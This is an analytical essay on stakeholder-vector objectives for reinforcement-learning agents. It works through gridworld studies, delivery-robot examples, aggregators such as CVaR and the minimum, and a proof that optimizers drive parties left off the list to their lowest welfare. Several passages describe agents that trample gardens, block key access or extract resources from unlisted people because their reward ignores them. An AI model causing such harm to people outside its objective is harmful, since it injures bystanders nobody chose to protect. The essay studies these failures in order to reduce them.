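# Stakeholder-vector objectives and the harms they leave out

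## From one agent's reward to a list of affected parties

A stakeholder-vector objective trains an AI agent using a separate score for each affected party. The agent learns to improve all the scores, often with extra weight on the lowest, whereas an ordinary agent learns to improve a single score. Researchers have used such objectives mainly to divide benefits fairly among a system's users. They might also improve safety, because an agent trained on a single reward has no reason to avoid harms that do not affect that reward. But someone has to choose which parties to list, and the harm may shift to whoever or whatever the list omits.

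### One agent, one reward

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for training programs to make sequences of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment and picks each action using a policy, a rule that maps its current state to an action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent's return is the total reward it collects over time, $R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

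For a sidewalk robot that delivers meals, the agent is the control program, and the policy is its rule for choosing the next move from its position and sensor readings. A designer might set the reward at −1 for every minute until the food arrives, so a ten-minute trip has a return of −10 without discounting. If the quickest route crosses somebody's flower bed, a well-trained robot will cross it, because damage to the flowers doesn't change the return.

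In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) built nearly this case in a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares. Three agents walk to an exit and lose 1 point per step. One of them owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if somebody walks through it. When the learning agent's objective gave the owner's points a weight of 0, it went through the garden. With a weight of 1, it took the longer path. With a weight of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which protected the garden and forced the remaining walker onto the longer path. The fence was worth building only at the higher weight, because another walker's trespass takes 20 points off the objective at a weight of 1 and 200 at a weight of 10.

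Something similar happened in East Hollywood, Los Angeles, in February 2026. The Daily Beast's *Food Delivery Robot Wreaks Havoc in Client’s L.A. Yard* reported a resident's claim that a Coco robot had uprooted plants in her garden and driven off with her fence attached. A Coco vice president described a lightly snagged wire border and a few disturbed plants, and said the company had offered to pay. Neither account ties the accident to the robot's training, so it is not evidence about reward functions. It does help show how many people a delivery affects, and a reward that counts only minutes includes none of their losses. The Korea Daily's *Troublesome delivery robots damage gardens, snarl streets* describes a near-collision with a scooter rider and blocked pedestrian paths at crosswalks, and McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, adds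 wheelchair users, restaurants and a cyclist.

### Why a more cautious agent does not help

One might try to make the robot more careful. Risk-averse reinforcement learning does this by training on the bad outcomes instead of the average one, and one widely used yardstick is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define it in two steps. The value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)$, is the smallest number $z$ such that the return is $z$ or lower with probability at least $\alpha$. CVaR then averages over everything from there down:

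$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_x(R)\,dx$$

In words, it is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average.

A betting game that Mead and colleagues use as a test shows the benefit of this approach. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each of which it wins with probability 0.8. Staking everything every time gives the highest expected holdings, about 268 tokens, but loses everything in roughly 74% of runs. With that strategy, the worst fifth of runs all end with nothing, so an agent trained on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ bets less.

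Suppose the delivery robot has two routes. The street takes 8 minutes on nine days out of ten and 20 minutes on the tenth, when traffic delays the robot at a crossing. The garden route always takes 10 minutes. The street is better on average, with a return of −9.2 against −10. But the street's CVaR is −20 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and −14 at $\alpha = 0.2$ (the mean of one 20-minute day and one 8-minute day), while the garden route's is −10 at every level. So the agent that maximizes its average return takes the street, and the cautious agent drives through the garden every day.

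The example's numbers were chosen to produce this result. With other numbers, caution would favor the street, but the garden owner's loss would still play no part in the choice. CVaR depends only on the probability distribution of the return, so two policies with the same distribution have the same CVaR at every level, even if one leaves the garden intact and the other flattens it. Some harm does affect the return by accident, as when a fence caught in a wheel slows the robot down, but the return then includes only the delay, not the damage to the fence.

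Caution works well against losses that the return already includes. Mead and colleagues also test their agents in a maze where the shortest path runs through a guarded zone, and crossing it incurs a random penalty. The best policy for average return crosses the zone, while the best policy for CVaR takes a longer path around it. If the guard were replaced by a garden and the penalty removed, the same cautious agent would have no reason to make the detour.

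Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, saw the gap in industrial control. They noted that most risk-averse methods use the variance of the return or its worst outcomes. In a chemical plant the return is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in that number when lives are at stake. In one of their test problems, every policy had the same worst-case return, and a policy that headed straight for the dangerous states had no higher variance than one that headed straight for the goal. They therefore defined risk separately, as the probability of entering a dangerous state, and capped it, which only works if somebody has marked the dangerous states beforehand.

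### The stakeholder vector and its aggregators

If the return leaves out other people's losses, the direct response is to add them. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) gives each stakeholder its own reward function and defines $G_i$ as the total reward of stakeholder $i$ over a run. The stakeholder vector is the list of these returns, $G = (G_1, \dots, G_n)$. A stakeholder can be a person, a demographic group or a company, and its return can measure income, waiting time or anything else the designers record.

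Keeping the entries separate has a practical advantage over adjusting a single reward by hand. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a logistics company whose agent maximizes completed deliveries. Deliveries go up, but service to some locations gets worse. When the engineers raise the reward for those locations, the agent starts to neglect others.

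An agent usually cannot maximize every entry at once, so it needs an aggregator, a rule that turns the vector into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum, $w_1G_1 + \dots + w_nG_n$. Fan and colleagues show its weakness with a two-user example. At equal weights, a policy that yields (10, 0) scores higher than one that yields (4, 4), and the order flips only if the second user's weight is more than one and a half times the first's. The minimum, $\min_i G_i$, depends only on the worst-off party, so (4, 4) ranks higher.

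CVaR can also serve as an aggregator, by averaging over the worst-off fraction of parties instead of the worst fraction of runs. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon with using it this way in 2019, to measure the worst-case mean loss among subgroups of a given size. CVaR ranges from the plain average to the minimum, because shrinking the fraction far enough leaves only the worst case, a limit that *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) also notes. The generalized Gini function, which economists devised to measure income inequality, covers the same range. As *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it sorts the entries and gives the largest weight to the smallest entry, the next largest to the next smallest, and so on.

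The choice among them matters a good deal. Suppose a delivery company scores its service to five streets, and three policies are available:

| Policy | Outcomes for the five streets | Sum | Minimum | CVaR (worst 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 9, 1, 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 7, 6, 6, 6, 0 | 25 | 0 | 3 |

The sum selects A, the minimum selects B and the tail average selects C. Kim and colleagues found the same sensitivity within a one-parameter family of aggregators that ranges from the minimum to the average, where small changes in the parameter can produce very different policies.

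### Bad luck and bad shares

CVaR can apply to runs or to parties, which makes two separate concerns easy to confuse. Caution about chance involves comparing different runs of the same policy, while concern for the worst-off involves comparing parties within a run. A policy that yields (10, 0) with certainty involves no chance, but the second party gets nothing. A policy that yields (5, 5) or (0, 0) on a coin toss treats both parties alike, but may leave both with nothing. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) handles the two concerns separately. It first measures the risk of each unit, then combines those risks with a rule that can penalize units whose risk strays from the average.

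The order of the two steps also matters, and researchers disagree about it. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability to a policy that always gives each of them slightly less than 0.5. The first policy gives both users slightly more on average, but in every run one of them gets nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore apply the aggregator to each run and then average, $\mathbb{E}[W(G)]$, which favors the steady policy. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, average first, $W(\mathbb{E}[G])$, and argue that the other order cannot guarantee fair treatment because $W$ is nonlinear. Kim and colleagues think the choice depends on how the policy is used. They use the run-by-run version when a single execution matters, and the other when the policy runs many times and its rewards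 accumulate. That seems right for waiting times, which can even out over a month. For serious harm the run-by-run version looks safer, since having faced the same risk as everyone else does little to help an injured pedestrian.

### Three things "merely relocates" can mean

None of these aggregators includes the outcome of a party that is not on the list. Let $H$ be that outcome. The objective depends only on $G_1, \dots, G_n$, so two policies that produce the same distribution of $G$ receive the same score, whatever they do to $H$. The earlier argument about the tail of the return applies here to the vector. For example, a resident on a sixth street could lose a fence every day under policy C, and no figure in the table above would change.

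The list is thus a reward specification too. Somebody decides who gets an entry, what the entry measures, which ways of affecting that party count (pollution, prices, a blocked sidewalk), and how the entries combine. Kim and colleagues take the stakeholders' reward functions as given. Siddique and colleagues assume that the environment supplies every component of the vector once the agent is in use. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed how to obtain a realistic picture of what others value. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) consider it infeasible to anticipate every unwanted effect at design time, so on their view more careful thought would not complete the list. Their example is a self-driving car that was carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians but not for the effect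 of puddles, and that soaks pedestrians by driving through one at speed.

Omissions of this kind can move harm from one place to another. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways, because monitoring every road costs too much, and so shifts congestion onto local streets. But the criticism that a stakeholder vector "merely relocates" harm can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence.

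It can mean that total harm is conserved and only the victims differ. The garden owner gets an entry in the vector, the robot turns into the unlisted neighbor's equally good garden, and the loss is 20 points both before and after. This is a strong claim, and the mathematics doesn't require it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that serves one user while a bystander stays outside its objective. It allows for actions that help both people or harm neither, as well as actions that help the user at the bystander's expense. A single case in which total harm falls, counting the unlisted parties, is enough to refute conservation as a general rule.

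A weaker claim is that some harm remains and falls on people who aren't listed in the vector. Suppose the robot now leaves all gardens alone but keeps to the sidewalk and delays a wheelchair user, causing 3 points of harm. Total harm has dropped from 20 points to 3, and the remaining 3 fall on someone without an entry. Showing that this happens requires measuring the effects on people outside the vector, which researchers have no reason to do in most experiments on fair reward vectors.

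The charge can also be about how the objective is specified, regardless of how much harm results. Designers who once had to decide what a single reward should count now have to decide whom the vector should list and what it should record about them, and they can make the same kind of mistake again. This can be true even if the system has hurt nobody so far, or if the vector greatly reduces harm.

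Each piece of evidence has to be judged against the three claims separately. A measured loss to bystanders supports residue, but it supports conservation only if the loss is as large as the gain it made possible. An argument that every list must omit something supports recurrence but is not evidence about quantities.

A different approach starts from side effects, which are changes in the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalizes. Designers subtract from the reward a penalty for how much the agent changes the world or what remains possible in it, instead of listing who might be harmed. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), for example, the agent pursues its task while preserving its ability to optimize other reward functions.

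## How the list is written and what each step can leave out

To train an agent on a stakeholder vector, a designer has to make five decisions: who gets an entry, what number measures how each party is doing, which causal paths from the agent's actions to the parties the model includes, how much each party weighs, and what rule combines the results. For the delivery robot, she might list the customer, the pedestrians along the route and the owners of the gardens beside it. She might record minutes of waiting, collisions and dollars of damage. Her simulator might track where the wheels go, but not what drivers do when the robot stalls in a crosswalk. She then has to decide how to weigh a customer's waiting time against damage to a flower bed.

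Any of these five decisions can go wrong without anybody noticing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the reason in a passage that Alamdari and colleagues quote, which warns that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". With a list of parties, the objective leaves out fewer things, and which things it still leaves out depends on the five decisions.

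### A worked proposal: "Be Considerate"

Amodei and colleagues also wrote that side effects matter mainly as a stand-in for harm to others, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. That suggests rewarding an agent for how others fare. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had a robot estimate another creature's prospects by imagining that the two had swapped places and judging the new position by its own rewards. A "selfishness" parameter set how much weight the robot's own prospects had relative to the imagined ones. They tested the method in a gridworld with a wandering cat, where either the robot or the cat could injure the other in a collision. More selfish robots injured the cat more often, which removed the only danger to themselves. Less selfish robots took longer to learn but harmed the cat less, although no reward was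 tied to harming it. The method depends on the same things being bad for the cat and the robot.

*Be Considerate*, the 2021 paper with the garden and the fence, drops that assumption. Alamdari and colleagues give the other agents value functions of their own. A value function $V$ assigns to each state $s$ the return that an agent can expect from there on. In the main setup the learning agent acts first, until it reaches a terminal state (the end of its task), and the others then act in whatever world it has left behind. Its reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is

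$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases}\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $F$ scores the final state from the others' point of view. Alamdari and colleagues call $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ caring coefficients. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the agent maximizes only its own reward.

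They propose three versions of $F$. All of them use a set of possible value functions, each with a probability $P(V)$:

$$F_{\text{mean}} = \sum_V P(V)\,V(s') \qquad F_{\text{worst}} = \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s') \qquad F_{\text{loss}} = \sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

The mean version averages over the possible value functions. The worst-case version uses only the value function that rates the final state lowest, however improbable that function is. The no-worse-than-before version compares the final state with the initial state $s_0$, so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than they started but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

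A small experiment shows how much these versions can differ. Six agents enter a grid through separate doors, and each wants to play with a doll. The learning agent plays first and chooses where to leave it. Under the mean version, it leaves the doll near most of the others. Under the worst-case version, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. Under the no-worse-than-before version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one of the six worse off.

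These formulas can be used without identifying the people affected. The $V$s can represent different people, different guesses about one person's wishes, or the combined wishes of groups. This is useful when nobody knows who will be affected, such as who will use a shared kitchen tomorrow. But if a single $V$ combines a group's wishes, one member's gain can cancel another's loss, even in the no-worse-than-before version.

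To treat parties differently, Alamdari and colleagues add an index. Party $i$ gets its own coefficient $\alpha_i$ and its own possible value functions $V_j^{(i)}$, where $P(V_{ij})$ is the probability that the $j$-th is the right one, and the term added at the end becomes

$$\gamma\sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V_j^{(i)}(s')$$

This objective is a weighted sum over a stakeholder vector, in which each entry is one party's expected future return. A minimum could replace the weighted sum.

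The clearest numbers come from a grid where two agents each build a box. Each agent needs wood, a hammer and access to a factory, but there is only one factory key. An agent loses one point for every step and another 100 if it never gets the key. Both agents act at the same time here, so the learning agent receives a weighted share of the other's reward at every step instead of a score at the end.

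| Weight on the second agent | Acting agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the acting agent gives very little weight to the other agent's points, it walks off with the key. If it returns the key, it loses 1 point and the other agent loses 90 fewer, so it does this at any weight above 1/90. Above a weight of 1, it lets the other agent use the key first, so it loses 8 points and the other agent loses 8 fewer.

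Returning the key cuts the pair's combined loss from 147 to 58, so including a party can reduce total harm rather than just shift it. Giving up the first turn only moves 8 points of harm from one listed party to the other. The fence in the garden experiment had a similar effect, since the extra steps fell on a third agent whose own weight was 1. Every weight between 1/90 and 1 produces the same policy, which is encouraging because the designer doesn't have to be precise. But that wide margin comes from the 100-point penalty, which the experimenters chose.

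Larger weights can also cause harm. In a version where the agents take turns, a high enough coefficient makes the first agent carry spare materials to the factory for the second, and Alamdari and colleagues found that this lowered the two agents' average reward. Because the score comes at the end of the task, an agent that expects a bad score also has a reason never to finish. They prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from any state, because an agent that might never finish would then expect an infinite loss, which it could avoid by finishing.

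In most of these experiments, the researchers trained the other agents first and gave their value functions to the learner, so it either knew what the others wanted or had only a few possibilities to consider. The results therefore show what an agent does with an accurate list, but not whether anyone can write an accurate list. Alamdari and colleagues warn that an inaccurate distribution over value functions could encourage harmful behavior.

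### Who gets an entry

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this decision "standing". He is writing about AI that acts on society's combined ethical views, whereas a stakeholder vector combines outcomes. But he argues that designers face similar choices when they program in an ethical theory directly, since a system that maximizes welfare must either count future generations or ignore them. In one of his examples, a self-driving car can go faster, which suits its occupants, or slower, which saves energy and suits almost everyone else. If the car learns its speed from its occupants' settings, nobody else has standing. One study he cites found that a self-driving car's programming could change its energy efficiency by 13% per mile, a large amount across a worldwide fleet.

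About a quarter of humanity is under 15, but Baum thinks leaving children out might have limited consequences as long as their parents are included, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. He worries more about leaving out future generations, because studies typically find that living people value later events less than present ones. He also worries about leaving out animals. A robot that manages livestock and learns its values only from people could continue the abuses of factory farming, or make them worse if it replaces farmhands who had some sympathy for the animals.

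Baum argues that even if the system is left to work out who matters, somebody has to choose the initial group of participants, because any procedure for deciding who counts needs one. He compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere first came about when men voted for it.

An objective can also leave out people whom the designers see every day. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, describe the unintended results of optimization as externalities, the economic term for costs or benefits to third parties outside a decision. In one of their cases, a company assigns its employees to time slots at the office water cooler so that they waste less time there. The mathematics includes every employee as someone who must get exactly one slot, but the objective contains only the cost of delay. The employees wanted the conversations,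 which strict slots break up. Because the company left their goals out, Nokhiz and colleagues class the employees as external stakeholders, even though they are on the payroll.

### What to record about them

Suppose the company now includes the employees. It still needs a number for how they are doing, and it can easily choose the wrong one. The repair that Nokhiz and colleagues suggest is an example. For each pair of employees, they add a penalty to the objective if the two have different slots and subtract a benefit if they share one. The benefit is what the pair's conversation does for the company, such as producing ideas, because the company's goal is still productivity. Two friends who talk about football would add no benefit, although Nokhiz and colleagues list social contact among the things employees want.

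Asking people doesn't settle the matter either, because different ways of asking get different answers. Seth Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, which makes the future slightly more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Some of the variation came from what the studies asked about, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to the method. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records her driving will speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire will save energy, and the designers of either car could claim to have measured what she wants. Designers can't ask cows or people not yet born, so they have to rely on somebody else's guess about what those groups want.

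Using one party's measure for another also causes problems. In the kitchen experiments they added in 2022, Alamdari and colleagues compared their considerate agent with one based on earlier work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. The comparison agent estimates the next cook's prospects by imagining that it will do the next cook's task itself. In one test, preparing food contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning up takes one step, but a cook with allergies needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two. The comparison agent had no allergies, so it only cleaned, and the next cook, who had them, couldn't cook at all. In another test, the comparison agent was tall and put the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter cook who came next needed an extra step. The considerate agent, which knew about the allergy and the height difference, avoided both problems.

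### How actions reach them

Even if the designer lists the right people and records the right things, the agent still has to predict how its actions will affect them. It does this with a model of cause and effect, which Saisubramanian and colleagues consider bound to be incomplete in any complex setting.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) found in *Epistemic Side Effects* that their earlier method missed the harm an action can do by changing what people know or believe, even if it does nothing to them physically. The earlier paper, *Be Considerate*, assumed that everybody can see the whole state of the world. Because people act on what they have seen and not on the full state, they replaced $V(s')$ with $V(h, s')$, where $h$ is the history of what the person has observed.

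They tested the change in a kitchen with a wet floor. The human can't see that the floor is wet but can see a warning sign. The robot's shortest path knocks the sign over, and the human then slips and loses 10 points. One version of the robot included the human's return in its reward but modeled a human who could see everything and so didn't need the sign. It knocked the sign over, as did a robot that ignored the human. The robot with the corrected model went around the sign, losing 2 points. In a second test, the robot could leave a cupboard open, revealing expired food. The human would see the food but not its condition, walk over, eat it and get sick, losing 8 points in all. Again, only the corrected robot took the one extra step to close the door.

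In these tests, the list included the human, and the measure for the human included the injury. The robot's only mistake was about how its action would lead to the injury.

*Be Considerate* also leaves out harms that come through other people's reactions, because it assumes that everyone except the learning agent follows a fixed policy. If a resident stops walking to the store because robots crowd the sidewalk, she has changed her policy, which such a model can't predict.

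### Weights and the rule that combines them

A party can be on the list and still count for very little. In another experiment, Alamdari and colleagues had an agent collect a package from a locked mail room and then leave the only key in one of three places. The list always included five colleagues who might need the key later, but they had access to different rooms. With a weight of 1 on the others, the agent left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. With a weight of 5, it chose a room that four could enter. It left the key in the common area, which all five could enter, only with a weight of 25.

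Alamdari and colleagues note that people's outcomes don't all come in the same units. This makes it harder to choose weights. Suppose a customer's entry is −30 for 30 minutes of waiting, and a garden owner's is −2 for $200 of damage, recorded in hundreds of dollars. An agent that maximizes the lowest entry will prioritize the customer. If the designer records the damage in dollars, the owner's entry becomes −200 and the agent will prioritize the owner, even though neither person's outcome has changed.

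Some values cannot be weighted accurately. Seth Baum points out that one person may hold that nobody should ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. Taken literally, both views have infinite strength, and they conflict. A designer can cap that strength, but then the system misrepresents people who really do refuse to make the trade. Baum also shows what can happen when designers give the weighting little thought. Microsoft's chatbot Tay updated its behavior every time somebody talked to it, so the people who talked to it most had the most influence, and a vocal minority taught it to be obscene.

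Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, present the 2021 method as a form of pluralistic alignment, which means fitting an AI system to the diversity of human values. They also suggest giving larger coefficients to people or groups with lower expected returns, or having each group vote on one value function for all its members. With a vote, the designer does not have to compare individuals within a group, but members who lose the vote no longer have their own entry.

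A weight of zero has the same effect as leaving a party off the list, as the garden owner found.

### Telling the omissions apart

An objective can omit a person, a harm to a listed person, or a channel by which a listed harm arrives. Let $h_{jkc}(\pi)$ be the harm of kind $k$ that policy $\pi$ does to party $j$ by route $c$, and assume for simplicity that harms add up:

$$\text{total harm}(\pi) = \sum_j \sum_k \sum_c h_{jkc}(\pi)$$

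Omitting a person removes one value of $j$ from the designer's version of this sum, along with everything that happens to that person. Omitting a harm removes one value of $k$ for someone still on the list. Omitting a channel removes one value of $c$, so the designer counts the injury but doesn't expect it.

The distinction is useful because each omission leaves different traces. Measurements taken afterwards usually include a harm whatever its cause, so a broken wrist is recorded however the fall happened. If the designer has left out a channel, the recorded outcome will therefore be worse than the model predicted, and anyone who compares the two can see the gap. If she has left out a harm or a person, predictions and records can agree perfectly despite the omission.

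| What the objective omits | Example | What the designer's records show | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Everyone outside a self-driving car that learns from its occupants | Nothing about them | Checking who else the system affects; taking complaints from people who don't use it |
| A harm | Office workers scored on waiting time who lose their conversations | Improved scores | Asking the workers what has got worse; recording a second outcome |
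| A channel | A kitchen user who slips after a robot knocks over the warning sign | A lower score than the model predicted | Comparing predictions with results, then tracing the cause |

An omitted channel should thus be the easiest omission to catch, but only if somebody measures the outcomes. In *Be Considerate* the entries are value functions, which are predictions, and the training doesn't check them against what later happens to the other agents. Harm through a slow channel can also appear after measurement ends. In a real city, a few extra falls would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the designer might need to run the robots on some streets and not others before she could attribute the falls to them.

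The categories overlap somewhat. The kitchen agent that forgot about allergies left out a harm to the next cook's health, but the ordinary records would have shown the error anyway, because the cook couldn't finish the meal. A false belief can be a channel or a harm. A false belief that the floor is dry is a channel when it leads to a fall. Some people would say that being deceived is bad in itself, which would make the false belief a harm. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward cannot directly penalize a false belief that doesn't lower the person's expected return.

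### Does it help that people can read the list?

The mistakes of a single reward can therefore recur at each of the five decisions. No procedure can make all five for the designer, because the designer must make some of them before the procedure can start.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about AI that combines many people's preferences instead of relying on a moral theory. (Kevin Baum and Seth Baum are different people.) They argue that this does not remove the need to weigh moral considerations but "merely relocates it—often opaquely". They are describing the relocation of a moral choice, not of a harm. How much harm remains depends partly on how optimization affects the parties left out, which is the subject of separate proofs. The box-building agents show that the remaining harm can be much smaller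 than the original.

Nokhiz and colleagues are more hopeful. Their method has six steps, from writing down the original optimization, through identifying everyone affected and pricing the externalities, to choosing the level of the organization that should deal with them. They recommend it partly because analyzing direct tensions between stakeholders can miss groups that nobody had thought of as stakeholders. But they admit that finding all the stakeholders and their goals remains a challenge, and that externalities give the search structure but are not a full method. So the six steps are most useful once somebody has noticed the overlooked group.

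Their main defense is that the framework makes trade-offs visible, so that people can act on them. One of their own formulas is a good test of this. A company runs aggressive promotions to raise its quarterly sales, and Nokhiz and colleagues propose that it maximize

$$\text{revenue} + \lambda W, \qquad W = U_{\text{company}} + U_{\text{customers}} - U_{\text{externalities}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight and each $U$ is a gain or a loss. The company's term is its revenue minus its marketing costs. Anyone who reads this can work out that revenue counts twice, for a total weight of $1 + \lambda$, while customers count only at $\lambda$. A consumer group could object to that and propose a different formula. If the company had tuned a single reward by hand until the sales figures looked right, the same priorities might have been there, but the consumer group would have had nothing specific to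 object to.

The formula also shows how a list can look complete when it isn't. Nokhiz and colleagues name the company's competitors as affected parties but give them no separate term. Competitors are presumably included in $U_{\text{externalities}}$, which could contain a careful estimate of every outside loss or of only a few. A reader who sees that term may well assume that the company has dealt with the problem, and stop looking. That is arguably worse than an objective that includes only revenue, because everyone can see how narrow such an objective is.

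The form of the list affects how easily people can check who is missing from it. In the version of *Be Considerate* with an index for each party, a wheelchair user could look for her entry and find it missing. She couldn't do this in the version with a single distribution over value functions, because it doesn't list individual parties. If a system learns people's preferences from data, even its designers may be unable to say whom it has left out, which is part of what Kevin Baum and Slavkovik mean by opacity.

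*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) proposes making more than a catalogue of viewpoints open to inspection, by tracking where each view came from during aggregation and auditing an agent's whole course of action. Such audits seem especially valuable for channels, because a list of names and measures doesn't show causal routes. But when everyone can read a rule, people can also exploit it. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers how people might manipulate the values that an AI aggregates, even by changing the makeup of society through fertility policy or genocide.

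The reply from visibility seems right but limited. Publishing a list makes some mistakes easier to correct but no less likely, and how complete real lists are is an empirical question. Publication helps most with missing people, as long as they are alive, know that the system affects them, and have somewhere to complain. In the earlier example of a delivery company that scores its service to five streets, a resident of the sixth street can see at once that hers isn't there. A resident of the third street, whose score is excellent, would have to realize that the company records delivery times but not blocked driveways. If the robots' routes also push car traffic onto her street at school time, the table won't show her that.

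## What optimization does to parties left off the list

An agent that maximizes a stakeholder vector has no reason to hurt or protect the people whom the vector omits. Their treatment depends on whether their losses would help somebody on the list. The sixth street has no entry in the delivery company's table. If robots can reach the other five streets faster by cutting across a driveway there, a well-trained agent will send them across it. If the driveway leads nowhere useful, the robots will probably stay off it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about AI evaluation in general, that an incomplete score is harmful only when an optimizer can exploit what is missing.

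### A shared budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out what happens when listed and unlisted interests compete for the same resources. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and assume that people want more of each. In their example, a website recommends content, and the attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. An attribute can also be one party's welfare. Sven Neth allows this reading in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the same model, and points out that it presupposes a correct way to trade one person's welfare against another's.

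The $L$ parties share a limited resource, such as room on the sidewalk. A state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the constraint function $C$ increases with each party's welfare. Party $i$'s welfare cannot fall below a floor $b_i$. True utility $U(s)$ measures how good the state is overall and also increases with each party's welfare. The agent maximizes a proxy for $U$, written $\tilde U$, which increases with the welfare of the $J < L$ listed parties and does not depend on the welfare of the others.

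Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the agent move through the feasible states in any way, as long as the proxy eventually rises to its highest possible value. They prove in Theorem 1 that if the world converges to a final state, every unlisted party ends at its lowest possible level.

Suppose the agent has finished optimizing and one unlisted party is still above its welfare floor. The agent could lower that party's welfare slightly without changing the proxy, which doesn't include it. This would free resources, because everyone's welfare requires some, and the agent could use them to help a listed party. The new state would stay within the resource limit and have a higher proxy value, so the agent could not have finished. The same argument applies to any unlisted party above its floor.

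Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, describes the mechanism in the Alignment Newsletter as extraction, in which the system takes whatever resources were serving the forgotten attribute and uses them elsewhere. The proof holds even if the agent has no information about the people it takes from.

### Four parties and 100 units

In the budget from the content example, four parties each start with a welfare of 4. The squares of their welfare levels can add up to at most 100, and nobody's welfare can fall below 0. An agent that maximizes the total welfare of the listed parties spends all 100 units on them, in equal shares. With three listed, each gets a third of the budget and ends at $\sqrt{100/3} \approx 5.8$.

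| Parties listed | Each listed party | Each unlisted party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| One | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Three | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Four | 5 | none | 20 |

With two parties listed, those two gain a combined 6.1 and the other two lose 8. With three listed, the three gain 5.3 and the fourth loses 4. The model therefore doesn't support the claim that a list only moves harm around without changing the total. The loss to unlisted parties can be larger or smaller than the gain it makes possible, and the total improves with each party added to the list, though any party left off still ends with nothing.

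The result for three parties looks acceptable if only the total matters. It looks much worse if the fourth party's fall from 4 to 0 means losing a home, which a fair accounting would score as −5 instead of 0. The total is then 12.3, well below the initial 16. The agent acts the same way in both cases because its objective includes neither score for the fourth party.

Longer lists make this kind of loss harder to see in the total. Suppose there are 100 parties, again starting with a welfare of 4 each, with a budget of 2,500 units, and the designer lists 99 of them. The total rises from 400 to 497.5, only 2.5 below the maximum, but the unlisted party still falls to 0. Anyone judging the agent by total welfare would probably call it a success.

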